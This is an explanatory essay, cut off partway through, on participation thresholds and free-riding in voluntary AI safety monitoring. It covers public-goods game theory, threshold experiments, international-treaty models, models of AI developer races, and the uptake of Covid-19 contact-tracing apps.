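# Participation thresholds and free-riding in voluntary AI safety monitoring

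## Why a monitoring scheme depends on who joins

In voluntary AI safety monitoring, organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) share safety information that no law requires them to share. Incident databases collect records of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Under compute reporting, a developer tells a government or another outside body how much computation it uses to train a model. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults, and developers can do it jointly or share what they find. Threat sharing means warning other developers about people who misuse AI systems.

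A voluntary monitoring scheme needs the right companies to contribute. But companies have an incentive not to, because they can often benefit from what their rivals report while reporting nothing themselves. Economists call this free-riding, and it can stop a scheme from starting even when every company would be better off with the scheme than without it.

### What six developers pay and gain

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers flaws that an attacker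 could exploit, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as an attacker's identity and methods; and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

Joining takes staff time before anyone shares anything. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the firms' experts and lawyers spent the year before the announcement working out what the agreement should cover. Each firm then needs people to write and read the reports.

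Sharing information also carries legal risks. Competitors that exchange information must comply with antitrust law, and details of a dangerous capability may fall under export controls. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clear guidance on both, and on when the public could see material that firms voluntarily give to government agencies. Taking part in a sharing forum might also trigger a duty to report to a regulator, in which case, as the Forum points out, firms would sensibly share less.

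The third drawback is lost secrecy. A report about a new flaw gives rivals some idea of how a model works and where it is weak. The agreement lets recipients use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which helps, but a rival's engineers will still know what they read.

Each firm that shares its findings gets the others' in return. A trick that breaks one company's safeguards may well break another's, and a firm that hears about it early can fix the weakness before its own users find it. Members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum reported concrete safety improvements at member firms after the first year. However, it was judging its own scheme, and the brief did not state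 how many reports each firm had filed, which is needed to tell whether some members free-ride on the others.

### Participation, coverage and quality

The participation rate is the share of eligible organisations that have joined. Every Forum member is party to the sharing agreement, so the rate among members is 100%. The rate is lower among all companies that train advanced models, and how much lower depends on which companies count as eligible. A scheme's organisers can often raise the rate by defining eligibility more narrowly.

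Coverage is the share of the relevant risk or activity that the scheme can observe. Suppose ten developers are eligible and six join, a participation rate of 60%. The scheme may observe nearly all misuse if those six handle 95% of all use of AI models, but hardly any if the people misusing models prefer those of the other four developers.

Meserole described how a developer can copy much of a stronger model's ability, without its safeguards, by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Once somebody releases such a model openly, anyone can run it on their own machines. OpenAI and Google can log attacks that go through their own services, but not what someone does with a downloaded copy of another developer's model. They still couldn't log that use if all six Forum members took full part in monitoring.

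A monitoring scheme also depends on the quality of participation, meaning how much each member contributes and how useful it is. A member can satisfy a sharing agreement by sending many trivial reports. The Forum warns in its brief about low-value noise, which is information without context or a clear bearing on the recipient's decisions.

A count of participants can mislead. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Forum also has six members, but only four companies are in both groups. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not part of the accord, which instead includes Nvidia, a chipmaker, and SpaceX, a rocket company. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which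 the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract on the last day of the year, receive a thin report long afterwards, and still keep its word on this point as fully as one that opens its records in January.

The word "threshold" also has several meanings in writing about AI monitoring. A participation threshold is the level of participation below which a scheme yields little or none of its intended benefit. A reporting threshold is the severity at which a member must report an event. Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, often fall below it. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies to a model.

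Changing a reporting or compute threshold can change the participation rate. If a scheme lowers its reporting threshold so that members must also report near misses, it collects more information from each member but places a greater burden on them, and some may leave. If a government raises a compute threshold, fewer developers are eligible, so the participation rate can rise even if no new members join.

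### How the benefit grows as firms join

How much an additional member adds depends on what the scheme does. Four patterns cover most cases.

The benefit may grow steadily as more developers join. If each developer adds its own jailbreaks to a shared collection, and the lists do not overlap, six lists are worth twice as much as three. Real lists do overlap, so later contributors probably add less than early ones. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* analyses this case, in which each new participant adds something, but less than the one before.

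The benefit of a monitoring scheme may grow roughly with the square of participation, because it comes from pairs of participants. If one developer bans an account for trying to write malware and the same person signs up with a competitor, the two companies can connect the accounts only if both share traces of the user. Six firms make 15 such pairs, while three firms make only 3. In a large population, the share of pairs covered is the square of the participation rate, so if half the population participates, a quarter of the pairs are covered. The same rule applies to phone apps that record contacts between people during an epidemic.

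The benefit of a monitoring scheme may also arrive all at once, when enough firms have joined. For example, a clearing house might publish combined figures on serious AI incidents at six firms. With only two or three contributors, a reader could easily guess which company had the accident, so the organisers publish nothing until five firms have filed. Readers therefore learn no more from four filings than from none. Economists call this a threshold public good, a shared benefit that appears only once contributions reach a set level.

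Finally, monitoring may be a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful participant sets the benefit for everyone. Suppose that five developers catch 90% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and the sixth catches 20%. Someone who knows the difference and can choose between them will go to the sixth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise argues that strong security measures at one company give limited protection if competitors deploy vulnerable systems that attackers can use instead.

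The table below shows the benefit as a percentage of what all six firms would produce together, assuming that the benefit steps up when the fifth firm joins and that firms outside the scheme do no monitoring.

| Firms taking part | Steady growth | Pairs | Step at five | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

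How hard an organiser with five members should try to recruit the sixth therefore depends on what the scheme is for. The last firm adds a sixth of the total value of the jailbreak collection and nothing to the clearing house. If the aim is to keep determined attackers away from dangerous help, all of the value depends on that firm joining. Most real schemes mix these patterns, so the same five members can be enough for one purpose and useless for another.

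The weakest-link problem remains even when every developer means well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes the unilateralist's curse. As more well-meaning actors decide separately, with imperfect knowledge, whether to do something risky, it becomes more likely that one of them will misjudge the risk and go ahead. If each of six developers has an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model by mistake, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will. This risk exists even though none of them is free-riding, and they could lower it by sharing what they know.

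### Free-riding

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of why groups fail to supply what their members all want. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size* (2016) summarises his theory as relating a group's ability to achieve a collective good to both its size and its composition.

In the simplest version, each of six firms can join at a cost of 1 unit, and each firm that joins creates benefits worth 3 units, spread evenly over all six whether they joined or not. A firm that joins gets back half a unit of what it creates, so it loses half a unit by joining, whatever the others do. Yet if all six joined, each would receive 3 units for a cost of 1. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) treats the general case and confirms that zero participation is the only stable outcome whenever a firm's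 own share of what it creates is less than its cost.

AI developers have many opportunities to free-ride. Grey and Segerie observe that a company benefits when its competitors improve their security, because the whole field becomes harder to attack, but would rather not pay for similar measures itself. Trout applies the argument to reputation. One developer's disaster could turn the public and regulators against all of them, so a company that neglects safety saves the full cost of care while its rivals bear much of the damage. This part of the case rests on analogy, chiefly with the nuclear industry after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, because no AI accident of that kind had happened when Trout wrote. Trout, who argues for compulsory insurance, also works for a company that insures AI. The incentive is still plausible, whether or not compulsory insurance is the right remedy.

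### When one firm can tip the balance

A threshold changes a firm's incentive to join, because a single firm's decision can now determine whether the scheme works at all. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses a game in which each player decides whether to make a fixed contribution, and everyone receives the good if enough players contribute.

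The clearing house in the earlier example needs five of the six firms to join. It publishes its figures, so firms that stay out can read them too. Having the figures is worth b to each firm, and joining costs c. Suppose one firm does not know what the other five will do.

If three or fewer of the others join, the scheme fails whether or not this firm joins, and joining wastes c. If all five others join, the scheme succeeds anyway, and joining again wastes c. Only if exactly four of the others join does this firm decide the outcome. It is then pivotal, and joining brings it b at a cost of c. So a firm that cares only about its own benefit should join if

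b × (chance of being pivotal) ≥ c.

Suppose that each firm joins with the same probability p, independently of the rest. One need not imagine directors tossing coins; p can stand for how confident a firm's rivals are that it will join. There are five ways for exactly four of five firms to join, each with probability p⁴(1 − p), so the chance of being pivotal is 5p⁴(1 − p). In a symmetric equilibrium, where every firm uses the same p and none gains by changing it, a firm that is neither certain to join nor certain to stay out must be indifferent between the two. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, c/b = 0.2, this means

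5p⁴(1 − p) = 0.2.

Two values of p solve the equation, about 0.54 and about 0.95. The scheme works if at least five of the six firms join, which has probability 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶. That is about 16% when p is 0.54 and about 97% when p is 0.95. The firms, costs and benefits are the same in both cases, and only the firms' expectations of each other differ.

In a third symmetric equilibrium, nobody joins. If a firm expects no one else to take part, it cannot be pivotal, so it stays out.

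Peña and colleagues studied such games in a large population whose members meet in random groups and gradually switch to whichever strategy has the higher payoff. In that setting, the lower value is unstable, while the upper value and zero participation are both stable. In the example, 0.54 is therefore a tipping point. If firms think the probability that each rival will join is below 0.54, joining is not worthwhile, so confidence drops further and the scheme collapses. If they think it is between 0.54 and 0.95, joining is worthwhile, and confidence rises towards 0.95. It stops rising there because, above that point, each firm can be fairly sure that the others will manage without it.

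Higher costs bring the two values of p closer together. The chance of being pivotal peaks at about 0.41, when p is 0.8. If c/b is above 0.41, the equation has no solution and no mixed equilibrium exists. A modest new legal risk that raises c/b from 0.40 to 0.42 would therefore eliminate the scheme's good outcome, even though each firm would still gain more than twice its cost if the scheme worked.

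Firms that can talk to each other could also agree that exactly five will join and the sixth will stay out. Palfrey and Rosenthal show that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium. Each of the five knows that the scheme would collapse if it left, and the sixth knows that it is not needed. But every firm would prefer to be the sixth. Full membership is not an equilibrium here, because any one of the six members could leave, save the cost of membership and lose nothing.

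If the scheme requires all six firms to join, every firm is pivotal whenever the rest have joined, so full membership is stable and no firm can free-ride. However, one refusal ends the scheme. A weakest-link good has a similar effect on incentives, because a firm that cuts its effort below everyone else's also reduces its own benefit. In experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that free-riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest where the single best effort counts for everyone. This is reassuring only if the careless firm wants the shared benefit about as much as the others do. A developer that cares little about biological misuse loses little by letting the common standard fall.

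The outcome also depends on whether a firm gets its cost back when the scheme fails. Palfrey and Rosenthal compared games with and without a refund, and found that each mixed equilibrium without a refund has a corresponding equilibrium with a refund and more expected contributors. In the six-firm example, if firms bear the cost only when at least five join, the lower value of p disappears, leaving one mixed equilibrium at about 0.95. A minimum participation clause, under which an agreement binds its signatories only once enough others have signed, works like such a refund. But it protects firms only from costs they have not yet incurred. A firm must still pay its lawyers if the agreement fails, and it cannot take back a secret it disclosed before the agreement took effect.

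The number of players also matters, because mixed equilibria "disappear" as it grows, in Palfrey and Rosenthal's word. If the example had 60 firms, of which 50 must join, the chance that any one of them is pivotal would never rise above about 14%, so with c/b still at 0.2 there would be no mixed equilibrium. Frontier developers are few enough that each can plausibly think a scheme depends on it, unlike the thousands of businesses that use AI models and might report incidents to a public database.

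These percentages are not forecasts. The six firms in the example are identical, decide independently and care only about b and c. Real developers differ greatly in size, talk to each other and watch what regulators may do next. People in experiments also free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, as Harrison and Hirshleifer noted. But real schemes share the example's structure. A scheme often has to get past a certain point to succeed, and a firm's willingness to join depends heavily on what it believes about the others.

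### The tipping rule and club goods

Many schemes have no fixed number at which they begin to work, but become more attractive as they grow. Let s be the share of eligible firms that already take part. Let joining be worth v0 + v1·s to a firm. Here v0 is what a firm gets even if it joins alone, such as expert advice on its own incidents, and v1 is the extra value at full participation. With a joining cost of c, joining pays once

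s > (c − v0)/v1.

With v0 at 1, v1 at 10 and c at 6, the tipping point is 50%. Below it members leave, and above it outsiders want to join. Legal protection for those who share information in good faith (a safe harbour) might cut the cost from 6 to 4, which lowers the tipping point to 30%. Raising v0 from 1 to 3 by giving lone members better service also lowers it to 30%. If v0 alone exceeds the cost, there is no tipping point, because even the first firm gains by joining. If the cost exceeds v0 and v1 together, recruiting more members won't help.

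The rule counts all firms equally, which is often wrong. When a scheme's value comes from coverage, one very large developer may push it past the tipping point when five small ones would not.

It also assumes that outsiders get none of the benefit. That makes the scheme a club good, meaning that members can exclude those who do not join. The Forum's private channel works this way, since only members receive the jailbreak collections and threat reports. A firm that stays out of a club saves the cost but loses the benefit, which it would keep if the scheme were a public good.

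Suppose that the clearing house in the six-firm example sends its figures only to members, and still needs five of them. A firm now compares joining with getting nothing, so it should join if the chance that at least four of the other five join is 0.2 or more. Once p passes about 0.51, joining is always the better choice. Full membership becomes an equilibrium, and the scheme can succeed every time instead of 97% of the time. It remains an equilibrium until the cost of joining almost equals the benefit, whereas the public version lost its good mixed equilibrium at a cost of 0.41.

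Much of this is lost when benefits leak to outsiders. In the tipping rule, suppose that outsiders get half of the value that grows with participation, perhaps because members publish their fixes. The gain from joining then rises only half as fast, and the tipping point in the example moves from 50% to 100%. Some leakage is unavoidable, and much of it is desirable. If members' reports stop an attack on a hospital or spare the industry a scandal, every developer gains, including those that refused to help.

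Excluding small developers can also hurt the members. A developer that cannot read the warnings will probably be easier to attack, and when safety is a weakest-link good, that makes the members less safe too. The Forum says it wants to bring in other frontier companies, which would reduce this problem, but each new member would be another rival reading the reports.

A club also does not by itself stop members from receiving information without contributing any. The Forum can keep non-members from reading a list of jailbreaks, but getting members to add to the list is harder. A firm that reports nothing still receives everything the others report, unless they track contributions and are willing to cut it off.

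## Experiments and models of reaching a threshold

Economists have paid people to play games in which a group must reach a threshold together, to see how the players form expectations about each other. Economists have also modelled what rival countries and rival AI developers would do in a similar position.

### Six players and a common fund

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a 2008 experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six people had a target of €120 for a common fund. Each player started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group reached the target, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost their remaining savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending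 on the version of the game.

An equal share of the target is €20. In the 90% version, players keep €20 each if everyone pays this share, but only €4 each on average if no one pays. In the 50% version they keep €20 on average either way, and in the 10% version they keep €36 on average if no one pays. Reaching the target is therefore clearly worthwhile only in the 90% version. About half of the groups in that version reached it, and most groups across all versions failed.

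AI developers disagree about how likely a serious accident is. A developer that puts the chance at 10% is in the same position as the players who did better by keeping their money, so it may refuse to join a monitoring scheme without meaning to exploit anyone.

Talking seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used nearly the same game with groups of 3, 7 and 11, and found that even a minimal exchange of feelings and expectations made players act.

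### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students negotiated: each proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

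When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In another version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, nine of ten groups bought so few that failure was certain, and the tenth still had a 93% chance of failing. These groups had proposed higher targets than the others, averaging 166 chips, but bought an average of only 77. In these groups, 82% of members gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

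The students' incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and the other nine members buy 135 chips between them, the tenth saves €6 by buying none but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of failure by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would like the others to buy it.

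In general, buying the expensive chips pays for an individual only if

range of possible thresholds ≤ loss ÷ (cost of a chip − its direct benefit),

which here is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Possible threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
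|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 version had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When the range was widened by five chips at each end, no group succeeded. Players still gave more than the zero that theory predicts, mostly by buying the cheap chips. They also cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

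AI monitoring has both known and unknown thresholds. The clearing house's threshold is known because its organisers chose it. But nobody knows how many developers must compare banned accounts before misuse becomes hard, so a developer can always argue that its own contribution would probably make no difference. Organisers may therefore do better to ask for a specific number of members than for as many as possible.

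### Refunds, rebates and thresholds set by rule

Experimenters define the step return as the value of the good to the whole group divided by the total contribution needed. People also give more when the step return is higher. In the clearing-house example, six firms each gain b and five each contribute c, so the step return is 6b/(5c), which is 6 when c is a fifth of b.

Palfrey and Rosenthal's theory predicts that more people will contribute if they get a refund when the attempt fails. The results of a field experiment with the Australian charity Life Goes On are consistent with this prediction. *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods* (2016) reports that offering refunds and rebates (the return of money above the target) raised both the share of people who gave and the average gift, provided the appeal had no seed money.

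Marks and Croson, in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, compared wasting contributions above the threshold, returning them and spending them on more of the good. Groups reached an equilibrium significantly more often when the surplus was wasted, probably because people then had a reason to aim for the exact threshold.

Companies could get much of the protection of a refund by delaying disclosure. A neutral third party could hold sealed incident reports, open them only once five firms have filed, and return them unread if fewer than five do.

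In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) imposed a minimum project size on players who met only once. The players often failed to coordinate, and the thresholds were "ineffective at best and often counterproductive". A minimum makes small contributions worthless if the group misses it. Organisers have little reason to impose a minimum where each additional report is useful on its own, as in a shared collection of jailbreaks.

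### From students to companies

Barrett and Dannenberg's players were students in Magdeburg who started with €31 each and knew the others in their group only by a letter. In the 2014 experiment, each group played one real game, after practice rounds with other partners. Only the range of possible thresholds differed between the versions in the table, so that difference very likely caused the collapse.

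The experiments with students provide much less evidence about how often a handful of AI companies would reach a threshold. The companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks its word this year can expect less help next year. They can also sign contracts, and there are few enough of them to notice who isn't participating. These conditions should make cooperation easier for them than it was for the students.

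Other differences make the threshold harder for developers to reach. No student gained when another lost money, whereas a developer may win customers from a rival that slows down or admits a fault. The students also learned exactly what each member had contributed, while a company can leave the important part out of its report. Companies differ in size too, and large and small developers could easily quarrel over what a fair share is. When players in *Resource heterogeneity* received between €20 and €60 instead of €40 each, they shared the effort unfairly.

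In each of the two groups that missed a known threshold in the 2012 experiment, a single member had bought far fewer chips than promised. Those groups had ten students each. One member could more easily cause a group of six companies to fail, which should worry anyone organising a small group.

### Why voluntary agreements stay small

The students could not leave their groups, but countries can refuse to sign a treaty, and no world government can force them to. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked which treaties would last if countries acted only in their own interest. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

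*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives an example with five countries. A country that cuts its pollution pays 4, and its cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country acting alone would therefore lose 1. If two countries act together, each receives 6 and pays 4, for a gain of 2, while the three outsiders gain 6 each without paying. A third country that joined would get 9 − 4 = 5, which is less than the 6 it gets as an outsider. If one of the two members left, the other would stop too, and both would get nothing. The treaty therefore settles at two members, and the five countries gain 22 in total, compared with 55 under full cooperation.

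If the cost of acting rises from 4 to 14, four members would each receive 12 and bear a cost of 14, so any group smaller than five would lose by acting. Each country knows that the treaty fails without it, so all five sign. Full cooperation is now stable, but the five countries gain only 5 in total. In this model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above cost divided by benefit, which is 2 when the cost is 4 and 5 when it is 14. A low cost makes cooperation more valuable, but it also lets a small group continue without the other countries, which then have no reason to join.

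In a version by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), ten countries choose how much to cut, and three sign an agreement. Total benefits rise from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise them to 200,000, so the agreement achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

A minimum participation clause changes whether a country gains by staying out. Suppose the cost is back at 4 and the five countries agree that the treaty binds nobody until all five have signed. Without the clause, a country that stayed out while the other four cooperated would get 12. With the clause, it gets nothing by staying out and 11 by signing, so it signs.

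The clause is hard to make credible. If one country refuses to join, the remaining four could drop the clause, cooperate anyway and gain 8 each. A country that expects them to do so will stay out. Barrett therefore requires that members would not want to renegotiate a threat when the time came to carry it out. Under that condition, the clause cannot keep membership above two in the example. Repeating the game indefinitely doesn't raise the limit here either, because punishing one country by giving up cooperation also hurts the punishers.

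Nearly all international environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Barrett observes that most treaties have more members than the clause requires, and suggests that it mainly helps countries coordinate. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, give it a larger role. In their model, the countries choose the minimum themselves, and a binding clause holds together a coalition of some but not all of them. The disagreement depends largely on whether members could really withdraw if one signature were missing.

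Barrett warns against carelessly applying the theory to firms. Where cooperation is legal, firms can sign a contract that a court will enforce. This solves the problem of members who break their promises, but no court will make a developer sign. Threatening outsiders with a separate loss can do more to make them join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that have not joined, and Barrett credits this with deterring free-riders. Large customers would have a similar effect if they refused to buy from developers outside a monitoring scheme.

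### Models of AI developers in a race

AI developers are also competing for a prize, unlike the countries in Barrett's model, which lose nothing when another country prospers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by skimping on safety.

Two teams are enough to show the mechanism. Let a team's safety level s be the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins, and let each unit of safety cost a unit of progress. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It will hold back if letting the leader win is worth at least as much, which requires

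s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises that level to 0.6. If the teams know they are level, neither can sustain any safety.

In the full model in *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities increases it too. A monitoring scheme that tells developers how close their rivals are could therefore make them less careful.

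In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), Han and colleagues model races that last many rounds. Two developers share the market in each round in proportion to their speed. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless one skips them and moves at speed s > 1. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

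Suppose that the final prize is much larger than all earlier income, and that a careless developer loses everything with probability p. Two careless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones, so they do worse only if p is above 1 − 1/s. But a careful developer loses the race to a careless one, so in a population split evenly between the two, careful developers do better only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but carelessness tends to spread. Below 33%, the developers as a group gain by taking the risk, not counting harm to others, so punishing all careless play would leave them worse off.

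*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds to this race the option to commit, before starting, to playing safe in every round. The commitment stands only if all parties agree. If a developer breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution may punish that developer by slowing it down. A developer that punishes the other also loses some speed. A developer that refuses to commit can take risks without punishment.

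At the speeds above, a punishment removes the cheating developer's advantage if it cuts that developer's speed by more than 0.5. If the other developer must give up 0.2 of its own speed to punish, the cut has to exceed 0.7, which is one reason to have an institution punish instead. Voluntary commitments of this kind can support safety where carelessness would otherwise spread, while sparing developers from sanctions where the risk is low. But this result depends on somebody noticing the breach and being able to slow the company down, so a pledge without either is much weaker than the commitment in the model.

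*Humans Are More Diverse*, a 2026 paper, compared how people and language models play an idealised AI race. In its game, unsafe play always earned more in the current round (2.4 against 1.0 if the opponent played safe) but built up the player's own risk of loss. People did not all play alike, and the language models adopted more extreme policies than they did. The models would therefore make poor substitutes for human players in experiments like Barrett and Dannenberg's.

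Two models from late 2026 deal directly with proposals to slow AI development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers labs that each choose how much computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the resulting drop in hazard, added up over the whole period, is at least

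Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π the prize's share of what is at stake. For three labs Gan gets 8.3% a month, of which the contest for the prize supplies 7.5 points. Labs bound by a common rule would accept the delay at 0.25%.

A voluntary pledge to go slowly fails in this model because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when three labs race and 6% when they follow a common rule. It is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the racing speed he had assumed, so these figures are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more informative than the exact percentages. For instance, if every lab had to raise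 the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a common rule. Their two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Everything then depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

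- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms starting level with safety research cannot keep up a joint slowdown.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing (keeping level with safety research) are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. Relative to their starting profit, two level firms each earn 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns slightly less than if it had raced from the start. As with the tipping point among six firms, the outcome depends on the firms' expectations.

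The two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, but Barrett's objection applies because both would later prefer to forgive the breach and start again. He finds that two players can always solve this problem with a milder punishment, but that this may fail with as few as three players, and there are more than two frontier developers.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest model for a fixed time before releasing it. When the danger is low, no amount of transparency makes the firms slow down, and when it is high enough, they can keep to a slow pace despite the delay. Monitoring makes a difference in the middle range, where the firms can keep to a slow pace only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

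This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models concern different uses of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, and a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to choose a lower level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a breach once they see it, so early detection deters cheating. An inspector could provide that deterrent while revealing less about who is ahead by telling the firms only whether each had kept to the agreed pace and keeping the details of their AI models confidential.

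## Covid-19 exposure apps: the 60% figure and what uptake achieved

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments asked their populations to join voluntary monitoring schemes. Quartz reported that some 50 governments released phone apps within about three months in 2020 to warn people who had been near an infected person. Many news reports said that 60% of a population had to use an app for it to work. Almost no country reached that level, but the app in England and Wales probably prevented hundreds of thousands of infections with about half that share of people using it.

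### How the apps work

*Performance of the Swiss Digital Contact-Tracing App Over Various SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic Waves* describes SwissCovid, one of the first national apps. It worked in four steps:

1. Each phone sends out an identification number over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and changes the number regularly.
2. Nearby phones with the app store the numbers they receive, and use the strength of the signal to estimate the distance.
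3. A user who tests positive gets a code. If the user enters it, the phone sends its own recent numbers to a central server.
4. Other phones regularly download those numbers and compare them with the ones they have stored. A phone that finds a close enough contact warns its owner.

An app can record a meeting only if both people have it. If users mix at random with everyone else, the share of contacts the app covers is therefore the square of its uptake (the participation rate), which is about 8% at 29% uptake and 31% at 56% uptake.

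Bluetooth misses some contacts even when both people use the app. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happened in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, using over 26 million contacts recorded by Norway's first app. An iPhone detected another iPhone only 54% of the time, but the app counted a contact if either phone detected the other, which raised the detection rate to 79%. With an even mix of iPhones and Android phones, the rate was about 80%. At 60% uptake, the app would therefore trace about 30% of contacts, instead of the 36% possible with perfect detection.

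Early users benefit least. A user's phone can record only about one in ten of the people they meet when uptake is 10%, but half of them when uptake is 50%, for the same effort.

Real users do not mix at random. Suppose a town has two equal halves whose residents never meet. If 58% of people in one half use the app and nobody in the other does, uptake in the town is 29%. The app covers 34% of contacts in the first half and so 17% in the whole town, twice what the square rule gives for 29% uptake. Knowledge at Wharton argued that the apps were effective only in fairly tight communities, such as universities. Experience in England and Wales suggests that this was too pessimistic, but an organiser with few users still covers more contacts if those users spend time together.

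### Where the 56% and 60% figures came from

Hinch, Probert and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App*, simulated a British city of one million people for NHSX, the digital unit of the National Health Service (NHS). They asked whether an app could keep the epidemic under control after a 35-day lockdown, once people went back to meeting as often as before the pandemic.

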